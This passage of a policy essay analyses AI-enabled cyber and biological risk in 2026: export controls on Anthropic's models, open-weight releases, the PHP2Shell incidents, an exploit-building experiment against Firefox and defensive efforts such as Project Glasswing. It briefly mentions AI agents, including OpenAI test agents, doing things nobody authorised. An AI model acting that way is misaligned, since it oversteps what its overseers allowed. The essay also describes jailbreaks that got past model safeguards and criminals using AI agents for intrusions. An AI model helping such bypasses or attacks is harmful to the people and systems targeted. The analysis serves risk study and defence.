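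Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. It had uncovered a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. By contrast, Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

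The public evidence does not settle who was right. AISI's results support the government's concern that Fable 5's safeguards could fail. But if GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, withdrawing Fable 5 took little away from attackers. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict similar models from other companies. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export-control agency BIS, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

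The restrictions ended in stages. On June 26 Commerce let a group of trusted partners, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5, and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score how severe jailbreaks are.

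### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect at once. Kessler told Congress that they don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

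*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the two legal grounds that Commerce gave for the controls. The first is a power to place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second is a power to require licences when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never before used the second power to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide.

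American law also recognises a "deemed export", which occurs when someone inside the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national. Whether Anthropic's customers were receiving an export depends on what the controlled technology is, and Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities.

| What Commerce might control | Who would lose access | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anthropic's foreign employees | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
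| Dangerous answers | Foreigners asking for such answers | Commerce did not say which controlled items the answers would help someone make or use |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS had treated remote use of software as outside its control |

The government's best argument for controlling all use is that foreign companies can use the answers for distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to reverse engineering a program. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version a computer runs, is not a deemed export, although a skilled person could use it to reconstruct some of the source code. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every answer a controlled release.

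BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power. The government's position therefore looks weak on access by ordinary users, but stronger on the transfer of model weights and perhaps on particular answers that a model gives.

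No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped its case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The November rule on rented chips largely avoids the same problem because it requires a licence for supplying the chips rather than for using them remotely.

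### Controlling access by nationality

The June order showed that the government can cut off worldwide access to a closed-weight model within hours. It could not have done this with PGP or with a model whose weights people had already downloaded. But the order failed to block only foreigners, because it also cut off every American.

A company can estimate a user's location from an internet address, but not the user's citizenship. It could ask hundreds of millions of people for identity documents, but determined foreign users would probably get around the check with fraudulent accounts like those Anthropic says distillers used. Nationality is also a poor predictor of whether a user is dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to enforce the order precisely, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a hospital in Britain lost it.

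The British politician Tom Tugendhat said dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. French politicians called the order a reason to support domestic developers such as Mistral. If allies respond by building or buying alternatives, the United States will have less control over what they use. Rozenshtein points out that controls on Anthropic's foreign staff could also exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

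The government exempted trusted partners and their foreign employees on June 26, which meant it was now judging the organisations people worked for instead of their nationality. Anthropic had already done much the same with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. It is feasible to check a hundred organisations but not every customer. However, limiting access this way leaves most people without the model.

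The order also gave the government leverage over developers. President Trump's June 2 executive order had asked agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share frontier models with the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. On the day of the partial exemption, another AI developer said it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Such pressure works on companies the American government can reach, but does much less to stop a Chinese company from publishing weights.

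### When any developer can release

Once one developer publishes a model's weights, other developers can no longer keep that capability private by withholding their own. Physicists had a similar problem in 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries not to publish experiments on nuclear fission because he feared that Germany would use them. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and physicists in America then published their own results.

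Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose several well-meaning people can each take an action that would do more harm than good. Each estimates its value separately, with some error. The action happens if even one of them is too optimistic, so it becomes more likely as the group grows, even if everyone's judgement stays the same.

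If each of n developers has a probability p of releasing a model, and they decide independently, the probability that at least one releases it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten developers and a 10% chance each, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

| Chance that each developer releases | 1 developer | 5 developers | 10 developers | 20 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
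| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

For the overall risk of release to stay at 10%, each of ten developers could have only about a 1% chance of releasing the model. Keeping the chance that low is hard when releasing a model can win customers.

Real developers don't decide independently. They read the same safety research and may share the same doubts, which would make a release by at least one of them less likely than the formula suggests. But they also compete, and after one company publishes a dangerous model, the others have less reason to hold back. Commercial incentives can also lead a company to release a model it knows to be harmful, which better judgement would not prevent.

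Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give some weight to the group's judgement instead of acting on their own. They could share their evidence, vote or let a common authority decide. The group can also be wrong, and if any member can block a release, one overly cautious member could stop something useful.

### GLM-5.3 and the case for open weights

With GLM-5.3, one developer, Zhipu, made this decision for everyone. It waited two weeks before publishing the weights, and in that time selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control what people did with GLM-5.3 after release.

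The delay gave those partners a chance to test the model and warn others, but it was short, and outside defenders could not run the model until attackers could too. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits, and they have no planned end date for this requirement. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with this capability would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Zhipu, but his concern is reasonable given what the model can do.

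Supporters of open weights also have practical evidence. Zhipu claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offers to scan open-source projects for bugs. Axios reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's test agents. The leading American models had refused to help, presumably because their safeguards could not distinguish the investigation from an attack.

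Open weights also let researchers study a model directly and let a hospital or bank run it without sending private data to another company. The June order gave foreign users another reason to want open weights, because no government can switch off a copy that is already on their own computers.

Defenders can get much of these benefits from a slightly older model, or from supervised access to the newest one, so not every developer has to publish its most dangerous model immediately. But someone has to decide which organisations get supervised access, and small companies and foreign users are likely to be left out.

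### American and Chinese policy in late 2026

As far as is publicly known, neither the United States nor China had required developers to get a licence before publishing a model's weights by December 2026. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release open-weight models, partly so that other countries would build on American technology instead of Chinese. But in August 2026, Axios reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as they began to rival closed ones.

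American export law may favour publishing model weights, because it generally exempts software that its owner has already made widely available. A company that keeps its weights private could therefore need a licence that a company publishing similar weights would not.

China's government has also promoted open-source AI, including in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. Its main rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China and were not written to stop companies from publishing model weights abroad. But a safety framework that Chinese standards officials published in September 2025 lists misuse of open-source models as a risk. The companies themselves seem to have made the visible decisions to hold back or weaken models in 2026, such as Zhipu's delay and Moonshot's weakening of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills.

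If the ten developers in the earlier example were split equally between the two countries, and each government made one decision for all its companies with the same 10% chance of allowing a release, the chance of at least one release would fall from 65% to 19%. If only the American government did this, the chance would be 47%, because five Chinese companies would still be deciding separately. American rules alone would probably achieve even less, since Chinese companies have published most of the strongest open-weight models.

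## From a capable model to serious harm

Premise 4 is that a group with a dangerous AI system could do catastrophic damage. To do that, the group has to produce a working means of attack, such as code that takes over a computer or a pathogen that makes people ill. It then has to use this against victims, and the attack has to do damage on a large scale. A model may help a great deal with one of these steps and very little with another.

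### What each step needs besides the model

| Step | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Having the model | Chips to run it on | Chips to run it on |
| Producing a working means of attack | Money, time and a copy of the target's software for testing | A laboratory, materials and practical skill |
| Carrying out the attack | A way to reach the victims without setting off alarms | A way to expose people without getting caught or falling ill first |
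| Causing damage on a large scale | Many important targets with weak defences | An agent that harms many people before health services can respond |

Criminals can buy some of what a cyberattack needs. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe describes an underground economy with payment channels, markets for hacking tools, and people who sell access to other organisations' networks. Saxe thinks no single task holds back most of this economy, but a model that criminals run privately could help with many tasks at once. The requirements for a biological attack are harder to get. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that a cyberattack needs no goods that governments can easily regulate, whereas making a biological weapon takes access to a laboratory.

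The hackers behind the WannaCry attack of May 2017 got their attack code for free. The US National Security Agency had developed the code in secret, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published it a month before the attack. The hackers, whom the American and British governments later linked to North Korea, built it into ransomware that spread by itself. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts in England. The attackers collected only about $140,000. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, so the damage depended heavily on how many organisations had not installed it. Within hours, a security researcher found a way to stop the spread.

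A simple formula keeps the steps apart:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Here p₁ is the chance that a group with the model produces a working means of attack, p₂ is the chance that it then carries out the attack, and p₃ is the chance that the attack does large-scale damage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a better model raises p₁ from 1% to 80%, while p₂ stays at 50% and p₃ at 2%. P rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 125. Each group is then 80 times as likely to cause large-scale damage, but 124 out of 125 still fail to do so.

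### The Firefox and Chrome experiment

The best public evidence about p₁ for an open-weight model comes from Epoch AI's work on GLM-5.3. Software developers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the repaired program. During this "patch gap", attackers can use the fix as a clue to the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines whether an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources could use GLM-5.3 to take advantage of the patch gap.

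They tested the six versions of Firefox that came out between September 17 and October 26, and gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each version appeared. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. It succeeded against all six, using about $1,000 of computing for each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

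The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, mostly on preliminary tests and on building a realistic offline copy of the browser's environment. That comes to about $17,000 for each of the six versions. RAND's lone hacker could not spend that much on an operation, but a criminal group easily could, and it could then attack each new version cheaply.

Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on those too. The same model and budget can produce very different results against different targets. The researchers warn that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have succeeded. One candidate was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due out in early November.

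GLM-5.3's safeguards did not stop the work. The researchers described the work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would, and none of the companies they used to run the model, including Zhipu, blocked them. In Anthropic's simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

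But the experiment ended before an attack would have begun. A criminal would still have to get Firefox users to visit the page and then use the stolen files or passwords. Criminals have done both for decades, so neither would be a great obstacle to stealing from some of Firefox's 200 million users. Reaching a large share of them before anyone noticed would be much harder. The attacks on the latest versions of Firefox also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Firefox's developer, Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27.

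### Black October

By then, some security experts were calling the month "Black October" because so many severe flaws and break-ins had come to light. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #84*, describe growing fears of a "hackpocalypse" in which hackers use AI to take out large parts of the internet. But the name covers different kinds of events. Some of the month's incidents resulted from human error, as Lake (2026) notes in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, and in others AI agents did things that nobody had authorised, which is a separate danger from misuse.

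The discovery that caused the most alarm was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. They could let an outsider take control of a website's server without logging in. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that several researchers found them with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's closed models. Somebody had noticed the problem in 2024 but had not thought it significant. One of the discoverers told Dan Lorenc's security team only that something was coming in PHP, and the team found the same flaw that night using a frontier model and a very basic instruction. Knowing where to look helped a great deal, as it did in AISLE's experiment.

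Attackers also knew about the flaws before the public did. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit them to October 17, four days before the fixes came out. Mass activity began shortly after the fixes. AI's part in the defenders' discovery is well documented, but the timing alone does not show how the attackers learned of the flaws or whether they used AI.

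Establishing whether any of these attempts had worked took longer. On October 26, the American cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaws as actively exploited and gave federal agencies three days to fix them. But CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation, according to *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026), and two security companies had retracted their claims of successful attacks. On October 27, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) reported that some attacks had succeeded. A day later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) described attacks by China-linked hackers on targets in four countries. The hackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the American government.

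That is serious, but far from the collapse people had feared. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reported that on October 27 the extent of successful attacks was still unclear and mass exploitation had apparently not happened. Much of the disruption that ordinary users noticed was precautionary. The message board 4chan stopped accepting posts while waiting for the fix, and several smaller sites shut down for the same reason. The Internet Archive did see attacks and briefly went offline. Its staff used Claude to repair their older versions of PHP and simulated attacks with models running on their own computers.

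### Break-ins with AI help

A series of break-ins at South Korean financial companies is better evidence that AI can let an unskilled person carry out attacks. The American security company CrowdStrike traced the attacker's servers and recovered records of the AI sessions. The attacker had used ARTEX, a Chinese AI tool for testing network defences, together with several language models. In Moon (2026), *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike answered "All of it" when asked what the AI had enabled this relatively unskilled person to do.

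CrowdStrike's findings pointed to a 26-year-old amateur in southern China, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Experts Expect 'Security Reckoning' As AI Tools Find And Exploit Software Bugs* (2026). The attacker had access to Claude but also used free Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, because Claude generally refuses illegal requests. One chatbot helped the attacker sell the stolen data. The identification is not certain. In *Fines won't fix problem*, Lee (2026) reports that Lim Jong-in, who chairs a Korean university's AI committee, warned against drawing conclusions about who was responsible.

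Korean regulators confirmed incidents at 16 financial companies and the exposure of about 100,000 people's personal information, though one person may not have been behind all the incidents. Several of the break-ins went through systems for employees or loan brokers instead of the banks' core systems. Meyers blamed those systems' poor security as much as AI. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from alarm about them, but the recovered session records are much stronger evidence than a guess based on how an attack looks. DeepSeek's models were not the best open-weight models for hacking, so the case suggests that a capability well below Mythos Preview's may already be enough against weak defences.

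AI also seems to have helped criminals who already knew how to profit from a break-in. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who used AI agents to break into networks and steal data, with people approving the agents' work. The criminals targeted an estimated 62 organisations.

Reports of software flaws rose throughout the year. The main American database recorded 45,207 between January and late July, close to the total for all of 2025, and Carrier Management (2026) attributes the rise to AI. According to *The Hackening Has Begun* (Kedrosky, 2026), 5.2% of all critical flaws ever reported had come out in October alone, with a week of the month still to go. These numbers don't measure damage. Defenders found many of the flaws, including more than 10,000 through Anthropic's Project Glasswing,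 and a flaw that its developer fixes in time may never hurt anyone.

### Would an open Mythos have been a disaster?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it warned that capabilities like the model's would soon spread and that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. Uren (2026) reads the agencies' warning as an admission that governments could no longer keep such capabilities from malicious users.

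On October 6, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the April warnings had been wrong. GLM-5.3 had reached roughly Mythos Preview's level, anyone had been able to download it for over a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. Lambert did expect a clear increase in security incidents, but thought existing trends would accelerate instead of risk suddenly jumping.

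Some evidence at the time supported Lambert. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* had quoted Jason Baker, a security consultant, as saying that many AI-made attack tools weren't very good. Baker also thought most attackers still lacked the skill to use AI on the scale they wanted.

But a quiet September is weak evidence of what would have happened after a release in April. By the time Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights, selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview for nearly five months to find and fix flaws. An accidental release in April would have given attackers Mythos Preview when that work was just starting. A month is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool and for investigators to discover that they have. CrowdStrike published its report on the Korean attacks the day after Lambert's article.

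After the PHP discovery, Lambert (2026) returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it and not being a security expert. Lambert conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a period in which the software industry would have to change how it works, at great expense, and gave more credit to people who had predicted instability instead of disaster. On the Firefox experiment, Lambert pointed out that an attacker would still need to set up a malicious website, so finding a flaw was only one of several steps.

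The two sides disagree less than the words "disaster" and "fine" suggest, because nobody had said how much damage would count as either. If Lambert is right, familiar kinds of attack should become more common, mostly against organisations with poor security. If the strongest warnings are right, small groups should begin to do what only states could do before, such as repeatedly shutting down well-defended hospitals or power companies.

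Both views predict an increase in new flaws, so counting flaws cannot show which view is right. Better measures would be money lost, days that essential services spend offline and people harmed, compared with the trend before GLM-5.3. Investigators would also need to find out which models attackers used, as CrowdStrike did. If most attacks involve models that were free before August, withholding Mythos Preview's weights probably made less difference than the warnings implied.

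Even a year without a disaster would be ambiguous, because either the danger was small or the defence succeeded. Mowshowitz compares the PHP episode to the year 2000 computer bug, which might have done great harm if people hadn't worked to prevent it. Comparing organisations that fixed their systems quickly with similar ones that did not would help to show which explanation is right. If the slow ones suffer little, Lambert's view gains support, but if they suffer badly, defenders prevented a disaster through a lot of work that they could not have finished in April.

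### What happens when novices enter a laboratory

Biology has had no comparable wave of incidents, so the evidence has to come from trials. The largest, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), ran from June to August 2025. Shen Zhou Hong, Alex Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups, one of 77 who could ask leading AI models for help and one of 76 who had only the internet. Both groups worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together represented the practical work of producing a virus.

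AI help made no detectable difference to the main result. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, which had no AI. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

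The trial makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting an AI-driven doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%. Doubling a small chance of success could matter a great deal if many people were trying.

Studies of written work have found much larger effects than the laboratory trial did. AISI reported that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable plan for recovering a virus. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, Christina Knight and colleagues found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without on biology problems they could solve at a computer. One would expect this difference if a lack of practical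 skill held back the novices in the laboratory more than a lack of knowledge did.

Newer models could change this because they answer biology questions better than the models of mid-2025 and may also need less from the user. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so people were not getting all the help available. A model that asks about each step and notices mistakes in photographs might give users more of that help. But as the laboratory trial showed, nobody can infer the size of this effect from written tests. Measuring it would take another trial with current models and considerably more participants.

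Someone using an open-weight model may also face weaker safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American comparison models, and users can remove the model's remaining safeguards.

A novice who completed the trial's tasks would still be far from having a weapon. A real attacker would have to obtain dangerous materials, which companies that screen DNA orders might refuse to supply. The attacker would then have to make enough of the agent, keep it effective and expose people to it, all without attracting attention. The trial tested none of these steps. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed even though the group had money and trained scientists.

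### Few attackers, or one success

Even if capabilities are rising as this evidence suggests, one could doubt premise 4 because few people want to cause a catastrophe. Most criminals want money, and an attack that provokes a national emergency is bad for business. In May 2021 the ransomware group DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days, and filling stations ran out of fuel. DarkSide then said its goal was to make money, not to create problems for society. Terrorists have more reason to seek mass casualties, but most have used guns and simple bombs, which are easier to obtain and more reliable.

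The usual reply is that a few attackers are enough if one success is bad enough. The expected number of successes a year is

E = N × a × s

where N is the number of people who could get the capability, a is the fraction of them who try to use it for mass harm in a given year, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose a million people could get it, one in 100,000 tries each year, and 1% of attempts succeed. That gives ten attempts a year and one success every ten years on average. If cheaper models then increase N to ten million and better ones raise s to 2%, the average becomes two successes a year, although people are no more malicious than before.

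Nobody knows the real values of a and s. They are also not independent, because the people most willing to attempt mass murder may be among the least able to organise it, as Aum's record suggests. AI help might improve their ability more than it changes anyone's motives.

The reply is strongest for a pathogen that spreads from person to person, because a single release could kill people all over the world. A single cyberattack usually hurts one organisation, which can often restore its systems from backups. The exceptions are attacks that spread by themselves, like WannaCry, and attacks that exploit flaws in software nearly everyone uses. Neither kind requires an ambitious attacker. The people behind WannaCry shut down parts of a health service while earning less than many ordinary ransomware gangs get from one victim. A flaw like PHP2Shell could give a similarly careless group access to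 thousands of websites.

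## Building defences before a capability spreads

WannaCry's victims had two months to install the fix that would have protected them, but many did not. If premise 3 is right and controls on AI can only delay a dangerous capability, their value likewise depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do in that time.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

The adaptation buffer begins once people can see clearly what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when that capability is widely available. Toner wants governments and companies to use this period for large defensive projects. To defend against hacking, they could help the operators of power grids and other essential services rework their security, build the newest models' capabilities into ordinary security software, and plan how an economy would recover from a major attack. To defend against biological attacks, they could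 stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and develop treatments that work against many pathogens. Toner, who is not an expert in either field, offers these projects as illustrations, and many of them require no AI.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while, which Toner supports. Forecasters can also lengthen it by predicting a specific capability before it arrives, so that preparation starts earlier. In 2025, Toner thought it was already clear that models would be able to help novices create known pathogens, so the time to prepare had begun.

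Toner doesn't promise that this plan will work. If several new threats and economic and political upheaval all arrived within a few years, she wouldn't "particularly like our chances". A new technique might suddenly make published models much better at hacking. Zhipu later did something close to this when it turned GLM-5.2's base model into GLM-5.3 in about two months. Essential services might also be too hard to secure in time. Toner still prefers this plan to permanent restrictions. She suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation really want only a year or two of delay so that defenders can adapt, which is close to her own view.

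### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to look for useful projects. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from AI, taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. People can adapt by avoiding a harmful use, defending against it so that it fails, or remedying the damage afterwards.

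One of their cases is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack essential services, such as a power grid. Governments could avoid some attacks by agreeing to track and prosecute such groups across borders, and by getting better at noticing intruders. Grid operators could defend themselves by using AI to find and fix flaws, and by sharing information about attacks. If an attack succeeded, hospitals with backup power could keep treating patients while engineers followed a rehearsed plan to restart the grid.

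No single measure has to be perfect. If each of the three kinds of measure halved the expected harm that remained, together they would cut it to an eighth of its original level. The remedies also work against attacks nobody predicted. A hospital's generator, for example, is useful whether a hacker or a storm caused the blackout.

Bernardi and colleagues also note that by 2024 two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, were already investing in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding flaws to spread.

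### RAND's model of how controls wear out

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, uses an economic model to explain why a government that relies on controls alone may eventually fail to contain a capability. In the model, each actor weighs the capability's value to it against the cost of acquiring it, so more actors seek the capability as the cost falls. The government tolerates access by some of them but has to stop the others. As the number it must stop grows, enforcement may come to cost more than the government can sustain, so controls can weaken even if the rules stay the same.

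As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose ten actors would pay $100 million for a capability, 100 would pay $10 million and 1,000 would pay $1 million. The government tolerates ten actors having the capability, and stopping each of the others costs it $1 million a year. The cost of the capability falls tenfold every 21 months, as in the earlier $100 million example.

| Months after the first model | Cost of the capability | Willing actors | Actors to stop | Yearly cost of enforcement |
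|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 10 | 0 | $0 |
| 21 | $10 million | 100 | 90 | $90 million |
| 42 | $1 million | 1,000 | 990 | $990 million |

A government that could spend $200 million a year would run out of money after about 28 months. Export controls that doubled the cost of acquiring the capability would extend that by about six months, while cutting the cost of stopping each actor to a tenth would extend it by about 20 months.

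Sytsma concludes that the failure of a control regime is not inevitable, because it requires three conditions to hold at once and policy can influence two of them. Raising the cost of acquisition mainly affects actors who were barely willing to pay. Sytsma also recommends investing in enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. Both approaches gain time, which Sytsma thinks governments should use to build defences and control the other things an attacker needs.

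### How much time defenders have

Whether the time is enough depends on the margin:

M = L − D

The defenders' margin is M = L − D, where L is the lag before others can obtain the capability and D is the time defenders need to prepare. If M is positive, defenders finish before the capability spreads. If M is negative, they are exposed for |M| months. A forecast that leads them to start work f months earlier raises M by f.

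For hacking, L was about 140 days, from the announcement of Mythos Preview on April 7 to the publication of GLM-5.3's weights in late August. D includes finding and checking a flaw, writing a fix and getting users to install it. In May, Anthropic said serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average. That average can include only flaws already fixed, so the eventual figure is probably higher. By convention, whoever finds a flaw gives the software's developer up to 90 days before making it public.

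Installing a fix often takes longer than writing it. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, after fixes were released, organisations took about 55 days to deal with half of the flaws on the American government's list of those under attack. About 8% were still open after a year. Organisations probably take longer to deal with other flaws, because those on the list are the most urgent.

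The table assumes that someone found, checked and reported the flaw on the first day.

| Case | Days to write the fix | Days to install it | Margin in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fix, half of installations | 14 | 55 | +71 |
| Fix at the 90-day limit, half of installations | 90 | 55 | −5 |
| Quick fix, 92% of installations | 14 | 365 | −239 |

Five months was therefore enough time to protect well-run organisations against flaws that developers fixed quickly, but far too little for the slowest organisations, which unskilled attackers are most likely to break into.

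The margin is much worse in biology. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, and they built on years of earlier research. With a five-month lag, the margin would be minus six months, not counting the time needed to make enough doses. One of Toner's examples, a universal flu vaccine, still does not exist after decades of work. If it took another ten years, the margin would be −115 months, and doubling the lag to ten months would improve that only to −110. Work on such a vaccine has to begin long before the dangerous model appears, and until it succeeds, something other than the model has to hold attackers back.

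### What Project Glasswing achieved

Anthropic's restricted programme for Mythos Preview is the largest attempt so far to use a head start to build defences. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

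The partners found flaws quickly. By May 22, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives a later total of at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July. That total came from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact was at least five times higher.

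No one has published how many of these flaws the partners fixed in their own products. The public evidence covers open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many maintainers are volunteers who were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reporting.

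Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has followed Anthropic's public ledger of these findings. In early September, just after GLM-5.3's weights came out, the ledger listed 202 fixes from 26,153 findings (Garrity 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421 fixes. On either count, developers had fixed less than 2% of the findings by the time the head start ended.

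That percentage makes the maintainers look slower than they were, because Anthropic had told them about fewer than one finding in ten. People have to check each finding before reporting it, which Anthropic calls the step that limits the whole process. But of the roughly 2,300 flaws the ledger listed as reported or fixed, only about one in eleven was fixed.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the backlog then grew, with nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes added to the ledger by November 2. Entries marked as duplicates had risen from two to more than 1,600. Garrity had warned that others would find the same flaws while Anthropic waited to report them. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it competes with Anthropic for attention, but its count uses Anthropic's records. Those records probably leave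 out some fixes, since Garrity traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number the ledger marked as fixed.

The findings were also less serious than they first appeared. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Attackers are known to have used two of the 442 published flaws. Garrity sees the low number as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, though successful defence would also keep it low.

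In June the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that developers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic would not release the details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, because attackers could use them. But this also prevented outsiders from judging how well the programme was working while there was still time to improve it.

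### Who was left out

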